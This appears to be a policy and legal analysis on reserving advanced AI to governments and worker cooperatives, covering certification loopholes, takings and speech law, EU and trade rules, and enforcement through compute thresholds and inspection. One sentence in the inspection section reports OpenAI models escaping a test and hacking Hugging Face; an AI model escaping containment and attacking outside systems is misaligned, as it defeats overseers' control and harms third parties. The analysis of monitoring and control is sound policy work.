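A cooperative with 1,000 workers, of whom 450 are members, would fail a test that requires a majority of workers to be members. If it moved 200 non-member data labellers to a subcontractor, 56% of its remaining 800 workers would be members, and it would pass without giving any more workers a vote.

The law could count as a worker anyone who works mainly on the cooperative's models, whoever employs them, and require the cooperative to offer them membership after a year. Inspectors would then have to check subcontractors' payrolls in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. A cooperative that needed several hundred specialists for a few months might have to turn some of them away. Many workers might also not want to invest in a risky employer.

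A subsidiary offers an easier way round the rule. Ten engineers could form a cooperative, which would get a certificate because all ten of its workers would be members. The cooperative could then own 51% of an ordinary company whose 3,000 employees did the work. Private investors could own the other 49% and take nearly half of the profits.

The law would close this gap if it treated a cooperative and every company it controlled as one organisation, and barred outside shareholders. Genuine cooperatives would find these rules hard to meet. If Mondragon's industrial division were a single organisation, about 78% of its workers in Spain would have to be members to make up for the non-members abroad. Converting subsidiaries also takes time. One Mondragon subsidiary in Navarre, with almost 900 workers, became partly worker-owned in 2008 and a full cooperative only in 2023. The law could allow a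 transition period, but an ordinary company could then promise to convert and spend that period building advanced AI.

A cooperative that rents all its computing from a private cloud company also qualifies, because the draft has no rules about suppliers. The cloud company could lend the cooperative the money for its training runs, become its only large customer and demand the exclusive right to sell its models. The members would still elect their board, but if the board refused the cloud company's requests, the cooperative could lose its computing, its loan and its income at once. Scholz and Tortorici report a similar situation in delivery work, where some Italian cooperatives in effect operate as Amazon subsidiaries and manage drivers on exploitative terms.

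Requiring cooperatives to own their computers would end their dependence on cloud suppliers, but it would also exclude most cooperatives. A milder amendment would forbid cloud suppliers from taking exclusive rights to a model, require them to give a year's notice before cutting off service, and prevent any company from being both a cooperative's main supplier and its main lender. Suppliers would probably charge more for these terms or prefer other customers. Cooperatives could avoid private suppliers by renting from a government-run cloud, but they would then depend on the government.

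### Who would issue and withdraw certificates

A ministry could certify cooperatives, but it would be judging the government laboratories' competitors. It could also threaten to withdraw a certificate because a minister disliked a model's output, the kind of pressure Thierer fears. Federations of cooperatives know the sector better, but they would gain members and fees by applying the criteria loosely. An independent board seems preferable, though in the United States the president could probably dismiss its members after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since issuing certificates looks like executive power.

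Whoever decided which organisations qualify would have to recheck them regularly, because organisations change. Scholz and Tortorici recount how several cooperative banks, including Austria's Raiffeisen Bank International, became conventional institutions listed on a stock exchange. An inspector who read only a cooperative's founding rules would miss most of the loopholes above, which lie in its loans, cloud contracts and subcontracting. Annual checks would have to cover all of these, and small cooperatives would find the paperwork hardest to afford.

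A cooperative could lose its certificate only because a few members had retired and left the rest in a minority. Withdrawing the certificate overnight could cut off a hospital that used the cooperative's model. It would be more sensible to stop new training immediately but let the cooperative run its existing models for a year while it recruited members. If it did not recruit enough, it would have to transfer the models to another certificate holder, though it might keep a copy of the weights.

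Governments are harder to disqualify than cooperatives. A court could rule that a government had missed its election and lost its certificate, but a government willing to cancel an election would probably ignore the court. The other members of a shared project could still use their shutdown switches, but if the project were purely national, the only people able to turn off the computers might work for the disqualified government.

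## Would the restriction be lawful?

If Congress reserved advanced AI for governments and worker cooperatives, the excluded companies would sue. They could claim that the government had taken their property without paying for it, that officials had acted without legal authority, or that the law restricted their speech. American courts give legislatures a lot of freedom to decide who may carry on a trade, so the companies would find it harder to challenge the ownership rule itself than the way the government acquired their shares, models or computers.

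### Bans and forced sales

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts apply it most strictly when the government acquires the property for itself, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to stabilise raisin prices required growers to give the government part of their crop for free, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins, $483,843.53, plus a penalty.

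The Court held that the programme took the growers' property, even though they might receive some of the profit when the government sold it. The government also could not require growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. Compensation is normally the market value at the time of the taking. Three justices would have reduced it by any amount the growers gained from higher raisin prices, but the majority refused.

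A ban is different because the government acquires nothing. The Court accepted in *Horne* that a new regulation can make personal property worthless without counting as a taking. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), it had let Kansas prohibit brewing without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. This precedent would support a law that only forbade companies to train advanced models.

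But Kansas did not start brewing beer itself. If a law closed private laboratories and gave their market to public ones, a court might decide that the government had in effect acquired the business. When a regulation leaves property with some value, judges weigh the owner's loss, the investors' reasonable expectations and the "character" of the government's action. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) calls the meaning of the last factor "often mysterious".

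A forced sale falls between a ban and a seizure. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. *TakeTok*, an essay in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, recounts TikTok's claim that the law was a taking. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because ByteDance could still sell the business.

An American AI company would have a better argument against the restriction if its owners could sell it only to governments and worker cooperatives. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, 3,000 employees who wanted to buy the company as a cooperative would need an average of $284 million each. If no government made an offer either, the right to sell would be worth very little.

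### Half the shares as a tax

Governments can tax people without compensating them, so it matters whether Senator Sanders's plan to collect half of each AI company in new shares is a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that calling the plan a tax makes no difference, since otherwise a government could take someone's house and call it a tax paid in land. Letting the owners keep half would not stop the plan from being a taking either, because the Supreme Court has found a taking where a cable box occupied only a small part of a landlord's roof.

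The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed the plan in their article *Sharing the Algorithm*, argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones but does not confiscate them. They think the main legal obstacle is whether the shares are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another. Under one reading of the case law, a demand for money or other fungible property is a tax, but a demand for a specific asset is a taking. Investors often treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has tested whether that is enough to make a demand for shares a tax.

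The fungibility argument is weaker for a stake of half a company. A few hundred shares are easy to exchange for cash, but a large enough block also gives its owner control of the board. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envisage the government getting a controlling stake.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But in *Horne*, a case about raisins, the Court explained that the oysters had originally belonged to Maryland, while the raisins belonged to their growers. AI companies' shares look more like the raisins, since no government owned the writing that trained the models.

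The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Lawyers disagree about which taxes this covers, but it likely covers a tax on property, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that theirs resembles one economically. If a court ruled that their tax was direct, it would be unworkable, because a $7 trillion tax would have to raise about $12 billion in Wyoming, which has about 0.17% of the population, however few AI companies were there.

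A safer bill would set the tax in dollars and let companies choose to pay in shares. But companies that wanted to keep control would pay in cash, so the public would get money but no voting rights.

### Taking the models

The government might want the companies' models as well as their shares. It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights, so developers protect them mainly by keeping them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. The case concerned safety data for pesticides, on which Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

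The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the government promised by statute to keep trade secrets confidential, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto could not claim compensation for data it submitted earlier, when there was no such promise, or later, when companies could see from the statute how the agency might use their data.

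AI companies have never had to submit their weights to the government in return for permission to operate. If a law made them hand over existing models, the government would probably have to compensate them. For future models, Congress could give notice that anyone who trained one must give the government a copy, much as the pesticide law gave companies notice of its terms after 1978. The companies would reply that the Court refused in *Horne* to treat selling raisins as a special privilege, and distinguished *Monsanto*, the pesticide case, because pesticides are hazardous. The outcome might depend on whether judges thought advanced AI was hazardous enough to be treated like pesticides.

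Musser suggests letting an arbitrator decide how much the secrets are worth. An appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients and had no procedure for paying them. Musser also notes that governments sometimes need not pay for property they take in an emergency. Congress could try that argument if a model posed an immediate danger, but keeping the model afterwards for a public chatbot would be hard to justify.

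### What a buy-out would cost

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by compensating the affected companies. The Court held in *Monsanto* that a taking is for public use if it has a "conceivable public character", even if other companies benefit most directly. A taking for a public AI laboratory would almost certainly pass that test, and a transfer to a cooperative might too.

The price depends on which companies the government buys. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, while the U.S. Senate summary of Sanders's bill valued half of the companies covered by the bill at $7 trillion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill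 applies to much more than sales of AI models. This wider scope probably explains much of the difference.

The table doubles the two estimates to get the price of whole companies. It assumes that the government borrows the money at 4% interest.

| Companies bought | Price | Cost per American | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $2 trillion | $5,900 | $80 billion |
| The top seven AI companies | $5 trillion | $14,700 | $200 billion |
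| Every company covered by Sanders's bill | $14 trillion | $41,200 | $560 billion |

The last price is about twice what the federal government spent in fiscal year 2025. The government would own valuable companies in return, but their value depends on the profits that investors expect. If the government slowed development for safety or sold access cheaply, it might never recover what it paid. Threatening the companies first to lower the price probably would not help, because courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's plan to take the property.

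### What a president could do alone

A president would need help from Congress to impose the restriction. In 1952, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorised it. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that presidents have the most power when Congress has authorised their action and the least when they act against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to authorise such seizures. A president who seized OpenAI without a law authorising the seizure would face the same objection.

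The government has more freedom if a company agrees. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) notes that Intel and the mining company MP Materials formally consented to sell the government stakes in themselves, so they were unlikely to sue. Harrell expects someone to sue if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts or permits. Under a 1945 law, an agency also needs authority from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency.

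Ackerman would rely on the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that officials regularly use the Act's power to put government orders first. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept contracts, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A president might try to use it to direct chips and data centres to a public laboratory. These powers would be much harder to read as permission to take ownership of a company or ban private companies from training models.

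In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government would have a better case for removing those limits from the contract than for making Anthropic retrain its model, because it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make a new product. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim enormous powers under an ambiguous law. jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the dispute ended when the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so no court ruled on the Act.

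Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without the government winning in court. Later in 2026, government directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026, so any later order under it would depend on Congress having renewed the Act.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment could be a more serious problem for an ownership rule than the Takings Clause, because the government cannot fix a First Amendment violation by paying compensation. American appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. But in 2001 one of those courts upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did rather than what it communicated.

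The argument for protecting published model weights as speech is weaker than the one for source code, because people can hardly read weights. The argument for protecting training is that developers choose what values a model expresses. Rozenshtein describes this question as unsettled. In a 2025 case about the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

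If courts treated training or publishing a model as speech, a rule based on ownership would look suspect. It would let a cooperative publish a file but bar a company from publishing the same file. The Supreme Court warned in *Citizens United* (2010) against laws that allow some speakers to speak but not others.

The TikTok case is more encouraging for supporters of such a rule. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. The government's reason, stopping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, was important and unrelated to the content of the videos. Congress could likewise argue that investors' demands for profit lead companies to release dangerous models. Its case would be weaker if it wanted to stop billionaires from influencing what people read, because a court could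 treat that as an attempt to control public debate.

### Trades already closed to ordinary companies

If no speech is involved, American courts ask only whether a legislature could rationally have thought that an ownership rule would serve a legitimate purpose. One of the closest precedents is a North Dakota law that lets a corporation own a pharmacy only if most of its shares belong to pharmacists who work in and manage the pharmacy. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1973. The law exempted pharmacies that were already open when it took effect, so their owners did not have to sell.

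Most states also bar outside investors from law firms. Model Rule 5.4, written by the American Bar Association, forbids lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers or to practise in a for-profit firm that non-lawyers partly own. The rule is meant to stop investors from interfering with lawyers' advice. The law firm Jacoby & Meyers wanted to raise outside money and argued that New York's version violated its First Amendment rights. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected the argument in 2017, and added that the state's interest in lawyers' independence would justify the rule even if the firm had the rights it claimed.

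Arizona abolished its version of the rule in 2021, Utah has experimented with outside ownership, and Washington, D.C., lets non-lawyers become partners if they work in the firm. The rule is a poor model for a cooperative, because a law firm that gave its secretaries and paralegals an equal share of the ownership would usually break it.

Nebraska's electricity system comes closest to the combination of owners proposed for AI. Only public power districts, cities and cooperatives sell electricity to the state's homes and businesses, but private developers own wind farms and sell the power wholesale to the public suppliers. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies train models but allow only public bodies to sell access to them.

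Nebraska's electricity cooperatives, like those elsewhere, belong to their customers rather than their workers. The state's public power districts bought out the private electricity companies, mostly in the 1930s and 1940s, so Nebraska offers no precedent for taking a business without paying. A local monopoly was also easier to justify for electricity than it would be for AI models, because each area needed only one set of power lines.

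### The European tests

Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves member states free to choose between public and private ownership. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2013 ruling in *Essent* (C-105/12), a government that relied on this article to exclude private AI companies would still have to justify the exclusion.

Dutch law allowed only public bodies to own local gas and electricity networks. It also barred network operators from belonging to the same group as energy producers or suppliers. The Court accepted that Article 345 covers a ban on privatisation, but held that the ban must still respect the free movement of capital, which lets investors buy businesses in other member states. The Netherlands therefore had to show that its rules served an important public interest and went no further than necessary. The Court left the final decision to the Dutch courts,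 and in 2015 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the separation of networks from energy companies.

A public AI monopoly might satisfy the first part of this test, because public safety is an important interest. Necessity would be harder to show, because several AI developers can operate side by side under a regulator, while homes cannot easily choose between competing power lines. The Dutch networks were also already publicly owned, whereas a government that took over private laboratories would have to pay fair compensation under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

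The legal argument for admitting professionals but not investors comes from a 2009 judgment on German pharmacies, C-171/07. The European Court of Justice upheld a rule that only pharmacists could own a pharmacy. It asked whether the rule applied equally to foreigners, served an important aim, achieved that aim consistently and was no stricter than necessary. The Court held that Germany could assume pharmacists' training and professional duties would restrain their desire for profit, and that Germany did not have to wait for proof that other owners would endanger patients.

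Supporters of worker-owned AI could use the point about proof, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for a catastrophe. But AI engineers have no professional body that can bar them from practising for putting profit before safety. In 2005, the Court struck down Greece's ownership limits on opticians' shops because Greece could protect customers by requiring a qualified optician in every shop. An AI company could similarly propose that an independent safety officer approve each release.

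In December 2024, the Court extended its reasoning to law firms in *Halmer* (C-295/23). A German firm had transferred 51% of its shares to an Austrian company that invested only for profit, and the Munich bar withdrew the firm's licence. The Court again asked whether the rule was non-discriminatory, necessary and proportionate. It accepted that such an investor might press lawyers to put returns before their clients' interests. Investors could put similar pressure on AI developers, but so could members of a cooperative who hoped to profit from a new model.

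An AI rule would also have to be consistent. If a country closed its own private laboratories but let everyone keep using American chatbots, a court could reasonably doubt that private ownership made AI dangerous. The EU's AI Act is another obstacle, because it is meant to stop member states from adding their own AI restrictions unless the Act allows them. The EU could pass an ownership rule itself, but opponents would argue that Article 345 leaves the choice between public and private ownership to the member states. No court has ruled on that argument for AI.

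### Trade and investment treaties

Foreign governments could object even if domestic courts did not. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised to open particular service industries to foreign suppliers. If a country has made such a promise without reservations, the General Agreement on Trade in Services forbids it to create a monopoly in that industry or require suppliers to take a particular legal form. A law that restricted advanced AI to governments and worker cooperatives would do both. The United States has made broad promises on computer services, but it is debatable whether they cover access to an AI model.

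Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that some governments, mostly in wealthy countries with strong AI industries, have adopted AI policies that discriminate against foreign companies and could break trade rules. She notes that trade agreements allow exceptions for aims such as public health, privacy and national security. A country that relied on such an exception would need to explain why it banned a foreign company's model but allowed an equally powerful one from its own public laboratory.

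Trade rules are hard to enforce. In 2005 the WTO ruled for Antigua in a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States did not fully comply, and the WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by only $21 million a year. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing.

Breaching an investment treaty can cost a government more, because some of these treaties let investors claim money from it directly. The United States has no such treaty with Japan, home of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. It has one with Singapore, whose state investment fund GIC owns shares in Anthropic. If the US government seized Anthropic without paying, GIC could seek compensation from an international tribunal. GIC would have a weaker claim against a ban that applied to all private owners, because tribunals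 often accept non-discriminatory rules that protect public safety.

### Which routes are easiest

The table ranks the American routes from least to most legally difficult. The order is a judgement, especially in the middle, where courts have decided few similar cases.

| Route | What is settled | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fund a public laboratory or buy shares from willing sellers | Congress may pay for either | Very little |
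| 2. Compulsory purchase at market value | Congress may do this for a public purpose | How to value secret models and AI divisions of larger companies |
| 3. Ban future private training but leave companies their assets | Legislatures may limit who carries on a trade | Whether training is speech, and whether reserving the market for others is a taking |
| 4. Forced sale to public bodies or cooperatives | Congress may order some sales | Whether owners must accept a very low price because few buyers qualify |
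| 5. Tax of half the shares | Congress has broad power to tax | Whether this is a tax at all, and whether it must be divided among the states |
| 6. Seizure of existing weights without payment | Trade secrets are property | Whether an emergency would excuse payment |
| 7. Seizure of a company by presidential order | The president needs legal authority | How far the Defense Production Act extends |

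The third route would let a legislature exclude private companies without buying them. It would be easier to defend if the law gave them several years' notice, because investors could hardly claim they had expected the companies to keep training models indefinitely. But AI could advance a lot in that time, and companies would probably ask a court to suspend the law while they challenged it. Such a challenge can take years, as in the Hornes' lawsuit over raisins, which lasted more than a decade.

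## Can the restriction be enforced?

If the government banned future private training, it would not have to buy the companies, but officials would still have to check whether the companies had stopped training. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The government would need to know where the chips are, who is renting them and what the renters are doing with them.

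No country appears to run such a system against private developers. The United States has parts of one, created mainly to keep advanced chips out of China or to make AI companies disclose risks.

| Step | What officials need to know | Who sees it first | American law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips and data centres | Where the chips are and who owns them | Chipmakers, exporters, data-centre operators | Export licences for some destinations, but no general register |
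| Check cloud customers | Who rents a lot of compute | Cloud companies | Licences for chips that serve Chinese and certain other companies |
| License training runs | How large a planned run is | The developer | No licences, but three states require disclosure |
| Inspect | What the chips are doing | Staff and invited evaluators | Mostly voluntary |
| Secure weights | Who can copy a model | The developer | California makes large developers describe their security |
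| Punish breaches | Who broke the rule | Regulators and courts | Fines under state law, and fines or prison under export law |

### Chips and cloud customers

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track, because a frontier model needs thousands of them and very few companies make them. A register could work like the one for cars. The manufacturer would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, later owners would report any sale, and data centres would report which chips they held.

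But a register of owners would not show who was using the chips, since a developer can rent them over the internet. The United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

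Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, a supplier who ignores strong signs of something counts as knowing it. This gives suppliers a reason to ask data centres about their customers, and data centres a reason to ask those customers who owns them.

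"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in training, the limit is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If those chips were busy 40% of the time, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. The limit covers linked data centres that share work, so a customer can't avoid it by using several connected buildings.

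A restriction by type of owner could use the same method. A cloud company would ask any customer that wanted more than 760 chips for a certificate showing that it was a public body or worker cooperative. This would be simpler than tracing the customer's parent companies, because the issuer of the certificate would already have checked the ownership.

Establishing what the customer wanted the chips for would be harder. Private companies also rent large numbers of chips for drug research, film effects and running existing models. If the law banned only training, the cloud company would have to distinguish training from these uses, and inspectors would have to check what customers declared. Export law also deals mainly with goods that leave the country or change hands abroad, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover data centres in Virginia or Texas.

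### Licensing training runs

A licensing law has to set the size at which a training run needs permission. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ operations after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If the law set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the developer would need a licence for any longer run.

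A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so the government can require an application in advance. A test of the model's abilities would have to wait until the model existed. A cloud company can also roughly check the developer's estimate, because 25,000 chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 116 days, even if they never stopped.

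Outsiders know much less than developers about how much compute a model used. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of the models without one are the newest leading ones. A licensing office would therefore need the developer's own records.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but doesn't require a licence. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* summary, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory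 disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million and dropped independent audits that were due to start in 2030. A revenue test spares small businesses, but it would leave a large gap in an ownership rule, because a new private laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before earning any revenue.

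### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold gets weaker as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability improves with extra compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

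On that scale, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.72) added 0.168 points, while better methods added 0.297 points a year. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ operations when the law takes effect, an equally capable one needs 10²⁶/6ᵗ after *t* years.

| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10²⁶ | Original compute that a new 10²⁶ run would match |
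|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

At this rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves in under five months and falls tenfold in about 15 months. But the estimate is very uncertain. Results from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, a tenfold fall would take seven months.

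A law that licensed only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would already miss some frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. MacAskill's treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁷ operations, higher than any estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database. The largest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶. If that estimate is right and efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could match Astra with fewer than 10²⁶ operations around the end of 2027.

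*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If smaller clusters can use these methods, a secret project is easier to run, and another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A predicts.

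Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. This is a fair defence of thresholds for now, but at the sixfold rate, methods become three times as efficient in only about seven months.

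A government could lower the threshold every year. Senator Sanders's shareholding bill would have the Treasury do this, whereas California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. But if the threshold were cut to a sixth of its level each year, after three years it would cover anyone who ran about 116 chips for 116 days. The licensing office would then deal with university departments and small companies as well as a few giant companies.

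The alternative is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that laboratories set common limits using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so developers could meet the limit and use that stage to make their models more capable.

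The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot measure that would let a seven-member commission define its own capability threshold. A commission could keep the definition up to date, but developers would find it harder to predict whether they needed a licence. A sensible law would probably use compute to determine who must apply before training, and tests to determine what happens to the finished model.

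### Inspection and punishment

Inspectors would have to check private companies for secret training and certified cooperatives for false ownership claims. So far, evaluators have mostly entered AI companies by invitation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators and publish figures on how the company allocates its compute. Inspectors would need figures like these to tell whether a company is using its compute to train models or to serve customers.

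But a company that invites evaluators can also set conditions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR could say that this evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. That may be enough for a voluntary report, but an inspector enforcing a ban would need to show the evidence to a judge whether or not the company agreed.

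Inspectors also need a law that covers the right events. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

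California has since passed laws to register AI auditors and set up independent bodies that check models for safety. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would require independent testing throughout training and deployment and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are not law and would apply to companies regardless of who owned them, but an ownership rule would need much the same powers.

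The punishment would also have to outweigh the profit from breaking the rule. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions. Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would add prison sentences. A court could order a company to delete a model, though that works only if nobody else has a copy. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

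### Models that anyone can download

A model is easy to copy, even though training it takes thousands of chips. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. A single server with eight modern AI chips can run it. Officials would have to look inside ordinary server rooms to find every private company that ran such a model, so a register of large data centres would be little help.

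An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, avoided this problem by not trying to control copies. The California State Assembly's analysis explained that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developers controlled, so downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A kill switch in a downloaded model would be hard to make permanent anyway, because someone who holds the weights can change them and write new software to run them.

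A government could still forbid companies to sell services based on open-weight models. This would work fairly well against cloud companies and companies that run popular chatbots, because they have to advertise to find customers. It would do little to stop a bank or an advertising agency from using such a model privately on its own servers.

The law would also have to say how to count further training. Suppose a private company downloads a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, then trains it for another 3 × 10²⁵. The company's own training is well below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Counting the total would bring the company under the licensing rule, though only if somebody knew how much compute the original developer had used.

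These problems would matter less over time if developers stopped releasing new open-weight models. Companies would have only the models available when the law took effect, while public laboratories moved ahead. But an American law could not stop Alibaba and other Chinese developers from publishing new models. American companies that could no longer train their own models might then build on Chinese ones. These companies would still be privately owned, and they would also depend on a foreign developer.

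### Companies that leave and countries that stay out

A private developer could respond to the ban by moving to a country without one. It might lose some staff and customers, but engineers can emigrate and the developer can send model weights abroad as files. The United States would also have less control over those weights than it once planned. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export classification for certain model weights, excluding openly published ones. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the wider rule that included this classification, and in November 2026 it removed the classification.

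Chips give the United States more influence. The remote-access rule applies to covered chips wherever they are, including those built into foreign-made equipment. It also applies when a data centre abroad changes its customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." The government cannot easily take back a chip in another country, but it can refuse to let the owner buy new ones.

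Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on. Congress could write a similar rule against private developers and apply it even if they moved to Singapore or Brazil. The November rule exempts most American companies, but an ownership rule would have to remove that exemption, because American companies are the main developers it would exclude. Chipmakers would also lose most of their largest customers unless public laboratories bought the chips instead.

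The United States would need help from other countries too. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making advanced chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have had security reasons to cooperate against China, but they might refuse to cut off private companies in friendly countries. France is home to the private developer Mistral and would have little reason to help the United States close it.

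China would be harder still to persuade. It could keep using chips it already had or made itself, and any restriction severe enough to slow its developers would give it more reason to replace foreign suppliers. The remote-access rule also came four years after the first controls on shipments, a long time in AI. A single country could therefore restrict private developers at home fairly effectively, but those elsewhere could continue as long as they had chips.

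### Whether licensing is feasible

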